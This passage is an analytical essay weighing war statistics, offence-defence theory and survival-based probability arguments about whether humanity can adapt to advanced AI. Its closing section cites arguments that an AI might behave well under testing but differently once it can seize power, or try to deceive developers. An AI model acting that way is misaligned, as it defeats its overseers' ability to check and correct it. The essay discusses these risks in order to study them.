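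He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. Each kept the real wars' start dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the whole record, so that none had a built-in trend. About 62 percent of these histories contained a 64-year stretch at least as quiet as the one after 1940, and 11 percent contained a burst of large wars like that of 1914–39. Both periods could easily be chance. By the usual statistical standard, the quiet would have to last another 100 to 140 years, well into the twenty-second century, to count as evidence of a real change. Even if no large war had happened after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

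Clauset's model gives a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. If that risk had not changed after 1945, the chance of having no such war by 2026 would be a little over 60 percent.

This is a strong objection to treating the long peace as proof of progress, but it doesn't show that there was no progress. At the rate of 1823–1939, about ten large wars should have begun in the next 64 years, and five did. A real halving of the danger would produce the same result, but 95 wars are too few to distinguish it from luck. Clauset acknowledges this and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He also suggests that peace in Europe may have hidden more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

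Clauset found that wars began at about the same rate between 1823 and 2003, and their sizes followed about the same pattern, even though armies acquired machine guns, tanks, bombers and nuclear missiles in that time. He calls this stability a "profound mystery". It is awkward for both optimists and pessimists about new weapons, because large wars became neither more common as the weapons arrived nor less common as people adapted to them.

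Cirillo and Taleb looked much further back, at 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, civilians included. They found a similarly heavy tail, in which conflicts ten times as deadly are four to five times rarer. The standard formula gives an infinite average death toll for such a tail, so they used a method that limits a war's deaths to the world population. After adjusting for population growth, conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths had killed about 18 million people on average, but the estimated true average was about 37 million. The historical record probably understates the average by half because it is too short to include enough of the worst wars.

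In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts that killed at least five million people were 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously, so several decades without one are weak evidence that violence has declined. Because the data are poor for early centuries, they reran the analysis 100,000 times with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed at random, and the heavy tail nearly always remained. They conclude at one point that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a change in violence. That conclusion is better supported than their later remark that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years.

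Optimists could cite the same dataset, in which no conflict in 2,000 years killed more than about 19 percent of the world's population. Even that figure, for China's Three Kingdoms period, covers decades of fighting and relies on old censuses. But Cirillo and Taleb warn against taking comfort from this, because a modern war, unlike one in ancient Italy, could hurt people in Australia.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller used the Correlates of War data to test several meanings of "decline" in war. He found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but found no downward trend over two centuries in how often wars happened or how deadly they were. He calculated that if there are 50 wars in the next century, the chance that at least one will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle is about 13 percent, or about 1 in 360 for each war. *What's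 preventing the next world war?* (2019), from the Mershon Center at his university, summarizes the results.

Braumoeller's figure depends on 50 wars occurring and on the old pattern holding for wars larger than any so far. By the Correlates of War count, the Second World War killed about 0.7 percent of humanity in battle. Spagat accepts that states did not steadily start fewer wars, but he calls the case for unchanged war sizes "weak and confused". Braumoeller compared the slopes of the power laws before and after 1945, could not show that they differed, and treated the two periods as the same. Spagat also objects that some of Braumoeller's projections extend to wars a hundred or even a thousand times larger than the largest in the data.

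Braumoeller did see some hope in international orders, such as the alliances and institutions that have kept peace among Western countries since 1945. He thought they reduce war between members but make it more likely between rival orders, and that none lasts forever.

### Evidence of a change around 1950

Other statisticians have tested whether and when war sizes changed. A program divides the record at different points, fits a separate pattern to each part, and keeps a division only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied this method to 95 interstate wars and found that the most likely date of a shift to smaller wars was 1950, the year the Korean War began. Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that the date is uncertain but the difference between earlier and later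 wars is clear. In the same article, Clauset doubted that the data are good enough to show this.

*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), by Brennen Fagan and colleagues, also found a possible change around 1950, along with others in the 1830s, around 1910 and in 1994. The University of York announced the result as *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020), and Pinker called the analysis "beautiful", but it found too many possible dates to settle that question.

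*Pi-Change* (2026) presents a newer method that lets researchers specify which dates they suspect mark a change. Given 1914 and 1939, the method divided the data in a way that supports either a long peace after the world wars or an exceptionally violent period before that peace. If the world wars were the exception, the decades since 1945 may be a return to normal rather than an achievement. The data end in 2007, so they exclude more recent wars.

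These results conflict less with Clauset's than they seem to. Nygård and colleagues used wars of all sizes, while Clauset's main test concerned large ones. Ordinary wars may well have become smaller since 1950 even if the chance of a gigantic one has not changed much. Gigantic wars matter most for human survival, and there have been far too few of them to show a trend.

### How wars become large

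*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares battle deaths from one year to the next in wars between 1946 and 2008. The largest wars reached that size by escalating. They were not unusually long and did not usually begin with intense fighting. Each additional year of a war brought about a 10 percent chance that deaths would at least double and a 1 percent chance that they would rise tenfold or more.

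Repeated multiplication of this kind can produce a heavy tail. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, perhaps because one country has only so many people and resources, but large interstate wars were as likely to escalate further as to subside. The evidence on interstate wars is thin, with only 18 that lasted more than a year, so the researchers had to apply the pattern from civil wars and speed it up to match the largest interstate wars. If they are right, a small war between states is dangerous mainly because nobody can tell at the start how far it will escalate.

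### The record since 2020

In July 2020 Reiter pointed out that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine. He thought there had been no such stretch since before Napoleon, and suggested that Pinker's vision might have been "only delayed". Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

*UCDP* (2026), the latest report from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, lists eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. They include those between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. The 65 conflicts involving at least one state were also a record. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, and only one year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 had a higher toll. Rustad, using the same programme's data, gives more than 255,000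 deaths.

These figures weaken the claim that war between states was disappearing more than the claim that war kills a smaller share of people. The programme counts a conflict once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year, so several of the eight were far smaller than a war on the Correlates of War list. Although 2025 had the most conflicts of any year since 1946, the deaths amount to about 3 per 100,000 people worldwide. The Second World War killed about 120 soldiers per 100,000 people in an average year.

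### Has technology changed the balance between attack and defence?

In online debates about AI risk, some optimists argue that new technology has rarely shifted the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Their main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013. The rate fluctuates but shows almost no long-term trend, even though weapons advanced from swords to guided missiles over that period. They add that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the world, and that reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper without a wave of biological attacks.

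Their explanation is that nearly every attacker also has something to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect their own computers. A technology that helps attackers in general therefore helps everyone's enemies too, and nobody gains a lasting advantage.

This is a reasonable account of rival states with similar weapons. But the graph is poor evidence for it, because war deaths do not measure the balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent. If an attacker needs a $3 billion army to beat a defender's $1 billion army, the ratio is three to one. The ratio was very high on the Western Front, yet World War I was one of the deadliest wars in history because governments kept attacking.

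Even if governments were more sensible, war deaths could stay flat while the balance between offense and defense shifted a great deal. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which a strong advantage for attackers makes war likely but also short and fairly small. In that model, countries do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must pay for large armies to deter attack and the wars that still break out are large.

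The rate also swings widely around its flat trend, from about 1 to about 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and a society destroyed during a peak gains nothing from a later return to the average. Small groups have had access to cheap genome reading for only a decade or so, which is too short a time to rule out rare, catastrophic attacks.

The balance between attack and defence has clearly shifted in some cases. Cannon made medieval castles vulnerable, and machine guns and trenches later favoured defenders until armies learned how to overcome them. Encryption has moved strongly towards defence. In the Second World War, teams of mathematicians could read enemy messages, but anyone can now download free encryption software that no government is known to be able to break. A count of cyberattacks would not show this change, because people responded to better protection by putting far more of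 their money and business online. Individuals can also become more dangerous while the balance between states stays level. One person with an automatic rifle can kill far more people in a minute than one with a sword.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more in the same kind of conflict. In its models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, more investment helps the attacker at first, then the defender as investment rises further.

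A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them separately, and defenders repair every flaw they find. If each side finds 10 percent, the attackers find ten flaws, of which the defenders have probably repaired one, leaving nine to exploit. If each side finds half, the attackers have 25 usable flaws. But if each side finds 90 percent, the attackers again have nine, and at 99 percent they have one. Something similar happens on land. Small armies leave gaps in a long border that a larger invading force can exploit, but the gaps close once the defenders have enough troops to cover the whole front, as they did by the end of 1914.

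According to *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, this pattern may help people anticipate the effects of AI that mainly does more of what attackers and defenders already do, such as searching for software flaws. The pattern gives optimists a better argument than the graph of war deaths because it explains why defenders might eventually win. But things could get worse before they get better, and the model does not estimate how long that would take.

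The result depends on both sides improving together and on defenders repairing the flaws they find. If attackers in the example found 90 percent of the flaws while defenders still found 10 percent, 81 flaws would be open to attack. Programmers also keep writing software with new flaws, so defenders never finish the search.

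## What can be inferred from having survived

Very large wars have been too rare to show whether the danger of one has changed. The track-record argument can still rest on the simpler fact that humanity has survived many new weapons. Probability theory helps to work out how much evidence this survival provides about the next dangerous technology.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the best-known rule for predicting from an unbroken run of successes. It applies when each attempt either succeeds or fails and the chance of success is unknown. Laplace first treated every chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, then used the results to revise how plausible each one was. After n successes and no failures, the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success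 and one imaginary failure.

If machine guns, tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons count as four cases that humanity survived, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5/6 chance, or 83 percent, of surviving the next one. Counting twenty military revolutions instead gives 21/22, or 95 percent. The first estimate implies a one-in-six chance of extinction, which would be terrifying even though 83 percent would be good odds for most purposes.

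That figure is weak support for pessimism too, because the risk it shows comes entirely from the imaginary failure the rule adds. With no cases at all, the rule gives a chance of 1/2, so in 1883, just before Maxim built his gun, it would have given even odds that the first weapon on the list would wipe out humanity.

The philosopher John Norton recounts how Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. Laplace took history to be five thousand years long, or more than 1.8 million mornings, and so put the odds that the sun would rise again at about 1.8 million to one. *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule only works for someone who has no reason to favour one frequency over another. Anyone who knows why the sun rises can dismiss the idea that it rises on 70 percent of days. Likewise, anyone who knows what a machine gun does can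 tell, without consulting any record, that it poses practically no risk to the survival of the species.

The answer also depends on how we divide the past into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. They disagree because each choice of trial implies a different starting assumption. Before any observations, the first seismologist gives a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/11.

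Sevilla and Erdil recommend a version that gives the same answer for any unit of time. After T years without an event, the chance of t more years without one is T/(T + t). The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 77 years ago, and there has been no nuclear war since. The formula gives an 89 percent chance of ten more such years and a 50 percent chance of 77 more. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula exaggerates the danger when the record is short and there is good reason to think the event is rare.

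Weapons have no natural unit like the year, so no formula can settle how to count them. Atomic and hydrogen bombs could be one case or two. An optimist could add the crossbow, the bayonet and the submarine, and continue until the list reached ninety-eight past weapons, for which the rule gives a 99 percent chance of surviving the next. The odds are also much worse for a series of new weapons than for one. After four survivals, the rule gives a 5/9 chance of surviving the next four. After twenty, it gives a 21/41 chance of surviving the next twenty, which is barely more than half.

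### How much each weapon tested

Adding harmless weapons to the list raises the odds only because the rule treats all cases as alike. A better method compares how well two rival hypotheses predict each case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the old odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

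Suppose that humanity is either capable, and would avert 99 percent of the catastrophes that could end the species, or fragile, and would avert only half. Machine guns, tanks and aircraft never threatened the species, so humanity was practically certain to survive them whether it was capable or fragile, and the likelihood ratio for each is about 1. These three of the four cases are therefore almost no evidence about whether humanity can handle a threat to its existence, though they are good evidence about how quickly armies learn.

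That leaves nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war would certainly have killed everyone, a capable humanity had a 99 percent chance of surviving until now and a fragile one had a 50 percent chance, a ratio of about 2. Someone who began with even odds between the hypotheses should now be about 66 percent confident that humanity is capable. But a nuclear war would probably have left many people alive. If a war had only a one-in-ten chance of ending the species, even a fragile humanity had a 95 percent chance of surviving until now, and the ratio falls to about 1.05. The absence of nuclear war is therefore better evidence for optimism than the survival of the species, because a fragile humanity was much less likely to avoid nuclear war than to survive.

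The same method works for years without a nuclear war. The table gives the chance of 77 such years in a row at four constant levels of yearly risk. The last column gives the probability someone should now assign to each level if they started with 25 percent on each.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 quiet years | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 57% |
| 1% | 46% | 29% |
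| 2% | 21% | 13% |
| 5% | 2% | 1% |

The years without nuclear war count heavily against an annual risk of 5 percent and practically rule out 10 percent, at which a run this long would have a chance of about 3 in 10,000. That is strong evidence against expecting a nuclear war within a decade or so. But the record does little to distinguish between lower risks, and most published estimates are 1 percent a year or less. A run this long is only about twice as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, although 0.1 percent means a war every thousand years on average and 1 percent means one every hundred. The run would have to last until about 2280 to be 20 times as likely at the lower risk.

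Assuming a constant risk of nuclear war is a simplification, since October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months. The near misses are also evidence, and they are more reassuring if they ended by design than if they ended by luck. Even if we knew the nuclear risk exactly, it would be evidence about the risk from AI only to the extent that the same strengths protect people from both.

### Which technologies make the list

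Survivorship bias also undermines the optimists' lists of harmless inventions. A list of only those technologies that people feared needlessly will look the same however often such fears are justified, so its likelihood ratio is always 1 and it provides no evidence either way.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas uses an example to show that the strength of evidence depends on how someone selects the cases. A man seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because no living centenarian has had a fatal heart attack, whatever they eat. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it.

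A fair list would include every technology that people warned about, whatever happened later. Asbestos, hydrogen airships and leaded petrol would all be on it. Public health experts warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison people, but companies sold it anyway, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

Optimists can reply that many of the technologies they cite were dangerous at first. Steam boilers killed thousands of people in nineteenth-century America before the government required inspections and engineers agreed on standards. Engines set many early vehicles on fire, and designers responded with firewalls and extinguishers. On this view, the optimists' examples are evidence that people can make dangerous technologies safe by trial and error, rather than a selection of technologies that were always safe.

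This reply saves the argument from circularity. But the claim is now about trial and error, which works only if people survive their mistakes and can try again. Some bias also remains, because optimists still tend to leave out technologies that people tried to make safe and eventually abandoned, such as the hydrogen airship.

### The anthropic shadow

Historians can often learn that a vanished state existed, even if they know little about how it fell, but nobody could ever find a record of past human extinction. The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that would have left no observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this shadow leads people who rely on the past to systematically underestimate how often catastrophes like asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions happen.

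The astronomer Milan Ćirković, one of the three, had set out the model behind this claim in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). The model uses the probability of an enormous eruption over some long period, which he took as 0.5, and the probability that humanity survives it, which he took as 0.1. Of 2,000 planets like Earth, about 1,000 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 100 of those. People would survive on all of the other 1,000. Of the 1,100 planets with anyone left to study geology, only 100, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

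If an eruption has probability P and humanity would survive it with probability Q, survivors find one in their past with probability PQ/(1 − P + PQ). The deadlier the eruption, the more this figure understates P, and the factor by which it does so grows without limit as Q approaches zero. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

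If that is right, a past without catastrophe gives no reassurance about the worst dangers. The effect on the nuclear record would still be small, because most nuclear wars would have left many people alive to write about them. If nine in ten would have left people able to study history, with P at 0.5 the factor is only about 1.06.

### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas argues that the shadow should not change estimates of risk. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and in his view it does not matter that they could not easily have had different evidence.

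In Thomas's Supervolcano case, one person lives on Earth in each generation until extinction. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack lives after a great many generations, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He checks the geological record and finds that eruptions came before a certain fraction of generations, and that none was fatal. Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that P is close to that fraction, just as someone who flips a coin many times should conclude that its probability of landing heads is close to the fraction of flips that landed heads.

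Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his own past. To test whether this matters, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and who learns everything Jack knows about the history of Earth. Jill would have been alive to notice if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she can estimate P from the record in the ordinary way. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about volcanoes, so if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

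The arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 is correct, but it applies to survivors who already know that the true chance is one in two and want to predict what they will find in the record. Jack instead knows what is in the record and wants to find the chance. Thomas identifies two effects that cancel out. Jack's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and once he has taken that into account, the eruptions he finds are evidence that the true rate is higher than the observed one.

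Suppose, for example, that Q is 0.1, that P is either 1/2 or 1/11, and that Jack looks back on eleven generations and finds one eruption. Life is about 280 times more likely to survive all eleven generations if P is 1/11 than if P is 1/2. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times more likely if P is 1/2, and the shadow argument is based only on this second ratio. Combining the two ratios gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11. One head in eleven flips of a coin would give the same odds in favour of a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance.

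The reasoning holds even if every eruption is fatal. Thomas compares a long past without an eruption to a coin landing tails a thousand times in a row.

Thomas makes the same criticism of a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who estimated the natural risk of human extinction. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. The three worried that this comparison might be misleading, because a species may have to survive for a very long time before its members can study their own past. Thomas replies that people discovered this long past through geology and biology, and that it is perfectly good evidence of a low risk.

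This helps optimists, because it means a long record of survival is evidence that a risk is low. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely survival was if the risk was low than if it was high. Humanity has 200,000 years of evidence about volcanoes and asteroids, 77 years about nuclear rivalry and hardly any about advanced AI.

### If there are many planets

Toby Crisford had made a similar case in 2022, in the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He also found a way to defend the shadow that relies on other inhabited planets. If there are millions of them, somebody will survive somewhere however high the risk is, so the existence of survivors is no evidence that the risk is low. A defender of the shadow can then say that Jack should think of himself as a random member of a group made up only of people who have lasted as long as he has.

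The strength of the shadow depends on which group Jack considers himself a random member of. Suppose every planet faces the same risk of extinction in a certain period, either 50 percent or 10 percent, and both seem equally likely at first. Jack's planet survives. By Thomas's method, his confidence in the higher risk should fall from 50 to 36 percent. If Jack thinks of himself as a random person from all the planets, including people who lived before the danger, it should fall only to 41 percent. If he includes only people who lived after the danger, it stays at 50 percent, so his planet's survival gives him no evidence about the risk.

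It is hard to see why he should choose the last group, since he wants to know how often planets die and that group leaves out everyone on the planets that did. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue more generally in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice of group does not affect the conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice knows that she comes from Wales but has no idea whether Wales or the United States has more people. If she began by thinking every split of the population between the two countries equally likely, she should become 75 percent confident that Wales has more. She gets the same result whether she imagines herself as a random person from those two countries or from all of Britain and North America.

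A group of only survivors is too small for a question about how many people survive. In the planets example, the method that Brewer and colleagues recommend gives 41 percent, so it weakens the evidence from survival only slightly. They support their claim about groups with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory to later work.

Even if the shadow has no effect on estimates of risk, survivors can still learn the wrong lesson about preparation. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, an online essay, imagines two civilisations. One watches for asteroids and deflects them, so it knows how often it has been in danger. The other does nothing and considers its policy a success as long as no asteroid hits. If one hits, nobody survives to learn that the policy was wrong. People who say humanity got through earlier dangers unprepared may be in the second civilisation's position, especially if those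 dangers have not lasted long.

Pessimists make the opposite mistake when they say that humanity's luck must run out. If the risk of nuclear war has been a constant 1 percent a year, it will still be 1 percent next year, however lucky the past was. A comment on the forum post *A pin and a balloon* contrasts a tank that enemy fire happened to miss in a dozen battles with a plane full of holes that can fly but can't land. The tank is as likely as any other to survive its next battle. Past luck is a reason to expect disaster only if the earlier dangers did hidden damage, as they did to the plane.

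### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The shadow argument was first made about natural disasters. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks a similar question about inventions, which he compares to balls drawn from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, and Bostrom does not credit wise policy for this: "We have just been lucky". He grants that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for many peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples had not invented them.

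His main example is a hypothetical easy way to make nuclear bombs. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, then the most famous nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, and on the walk he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make.

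Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics, but the method would have leaked or foreign scientists would have discovered it. Governments could also have tried to confiscate the world's glass, but pieces would have been lying around for years. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and stop using electricity, and the authorities execute anyone who keeps forbidden materials, while in the pessimistic one, law and order collapse completely.

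Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from carrying out terrible crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (the Second World War killed about 3 percent) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

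Several writers, including Engler and Fischer (2024) in *Drawing blanks and winning*, have tried to estimate the danger from the balls drawn so far. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule and finds that the lack of a black ball so far gives little reason to expect none in future. As with weapons, the rule gives only about even odds of drawing as many balls again without a black one. If AI speeds up invention, people could make that many draws within decades. According to its summary, the model may be too naive. It also has the same weakness as every other use of the rule, because much of the estimated danger comes from the starting assumption.

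The record also fits an urn with no black balls about as well as one with very few. If one ball in 1,000 is black, the chance of drawing 100 balls without finding it is 90 percent, compared with 100 percent if none is black. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, argues that statistics cannot settle the question until somebody draws a black ball or the urn is empty. This also weakens Bostrom's remark about luck, because we would have needed no luck if the urn had no black balls.

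Ćirković, a former co-author of Bostrom's, thinks that the urn is a very crude model of the real world and that luck is hard to prove in science. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that engineers don't draw blindly but develop, test and improve each technology in steps, usually starting from neighbouring ones, so researchers could map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. He compares this to how a car mechanic works, without needing to know every one of a car's thousands of parts because he knows which groups of parts do what. Inventions can also make one another less dangerous, as vaccines do for some biological weapons, whereas drawing one ball from an urn does not change the colour of the rest.

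If researchers could foresee which technologies would be dangerous, humanity would not have to rely on luck. But such predictions are hard even for experts. Rutherford understood the atom as well as anyone alive, and he dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy twelve years before Hiroshima.

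## Whether advanced AI lacks the conditions that made adaptation possible

Armies and governments foresaw very little about the weapons of the twentieth century, and they adapted mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. At least six conditions helped:

1. Early failures left people alive to learn from them.
2. People could see that something had failed.
3. Institutions could change while the weapon was still developing.
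4. The weapons had no aims of their own.
5. Rulers needed people as soldiers and workers.
6. Rival powers could copy the weapon and check one another.

These conditions have never held for everyone. The Moriori had only weeks to respond to muskets, and for decades almost nobody knew how close B-59's captain may have come to firing a nuclear torpedo. Advanced AI would undermine the argument from humanity's record only if it weakened the conditions much further than earlier weapons did.

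### Survivable failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that humanity will get only one real attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, because it could kill everyone if its makers get its goals badly wrong. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that scientists might overcome all the difficulties he listed in getting those goals right, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

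In a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares superintelligence to a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, although its engineers had tested it on Earth, knew the physics and had experience from earlier probes. The best guess is that fuel vapour leaked into the pipes over eleven months in space, which no test on the ground had reproduced.

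Yudkowsky thinks AI developers face a harder version of this problem. People can be sure of surviving an experiment only if the AI in it cannot kill them. But an AI that behaves well when it cannot seize power may behave differently when it can, just as a person who can be trusted with ten dollars may steal a billion.

His military example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929 with the First World War in mind. French planners expected an attacker to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans were faster, and France had no chance to rebuild its defences. (Yudkowsky exaggerates how far the line extended. The strongest forts stopped near the Belgian border, because France planned to fight in Belgium.)

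The French Third Republic had only one attempt, but its allies learned from the defeat and came back in 1944. In every disaster with earlier weapons, somebody outside the disaster survived to adapt. Yudkowsky's argument is new because his conclusion depends on superintelligence leaving nobody outside the disaster to adapt. Having only one attempt also doesn't make failure likely. One reader of the essay pointed out that the German attack on France was a single attempt too, and it worked.

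The usual reply is that developers can learn a lot before the dangerous attempt. Readers quoted several versions of this reply in the comments on *Irretrievability*, all written in response to Yudkowsky's earlier work. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects ordinary trial and error to teach people much about alignment, which means giving an AI goals that fit what people want. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let developers catch them and study the problem.

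Yudkowsky agrees that people will learn something from weaker systems, but doubts they will learn enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what works on weaker AI will still work on stronger AI, and stories about space probes cannot measure that. His argument shows that a long run of harmless failures can't guarantee a harmless outcome at the end, but not that the outcome will probably be fatal. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, likewise concludes that the book leaves open how hard alignment is and whether a badly aligned AI could defeat humanity.

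### Visible failures

In 1941 the British learned from photographs that their bombers were missing their targets. A capable AI could make similar checks on its own behaviour much less reliable if it recognised when people were testing it and behaved well until they stopped.

People may also fail to understand what they find. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI models have developed abilities that no one predicted. Tools for examining a model's internal workings sometimes produce convincing explanations that are wrong.

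In 2016, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about an AI that was wiping out humanity. Schmidt thought people would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was worried about existential risk, although mainly from people misusing AI.

A better reply is that developers can study an AI far more closely than any general could study an enemy. They can copy it, run the copies in thousands of slightly different situations, rerun it with one thing changed, and examine its internal workings as it runs. Historians have no such way to test how 1918 would have gone without tanks. This is an advantage over earlier weapons, provided the model behaves the same way outside the laboratory as in it.

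People can notice a failure and still draw the wrong lesson from it. European officers saw what machine guns did in Manchuria, and many concluded that attackers needed better morale. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect a similar problem with AI accidents. They think an accident is likely to lead to a ban on more powerful systems only if an AI clearly caused it and a small technical change could not have prevented it. People will always be tempted to blame an operator or fix one feature, much as the Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip for the false warnings of 1980.

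### Time for institutions to change

The military analyst Paul Scharre worries that armies competing for speed will hand more and more decisions to machines, until the fighting is too fast for commanders to follow. He compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged, partly because of automated trading, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. War has no equivalent to the automatic trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast, because nobody has the authority to impose one.

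In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) gives speed less weight, arguing that an army directed by a superhuman AI would still lose drones and vehicles to enemy fire, so it could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them. Opponents would also respond with jammers and nets, as both sides have in Ukraine. This is a good reason to doubt that a faster army would win quickly and with few losses, but it does little to address Scharre's worry that machines could turn a small clash into a war before anyone had decided to fight one.

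Optimists also argue more broadly that there is time to adapt because important technologies spread slowly. A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and depends on other inventions for its full effect. Electricity is the standard example. Factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came only after they rebuilt production lines so that each machine had its own motor.

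*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies this idea to armed forces. Engineers had a practical generator by 1871 and a steam turbine to drive one by 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, through radio, searchlights and submarine motors, and navies and armies kept finding new uses for it between the wars. Informed observers did not rank it among the century's three great influences on naval warfare until after 1945. By that measure, its military effects took about seventy years to develop fully, while armies took thirteen years to find a working counter to the machine gun. If AI is similar, governments have decades to adapt.

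In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this reasoning to society. They distinguish three stages: inventing an AI method, making useful products with it, and slowly reorganising work around those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and these are strictest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. On this view, people will have many opportunities to restrict a system before it controls anything important.

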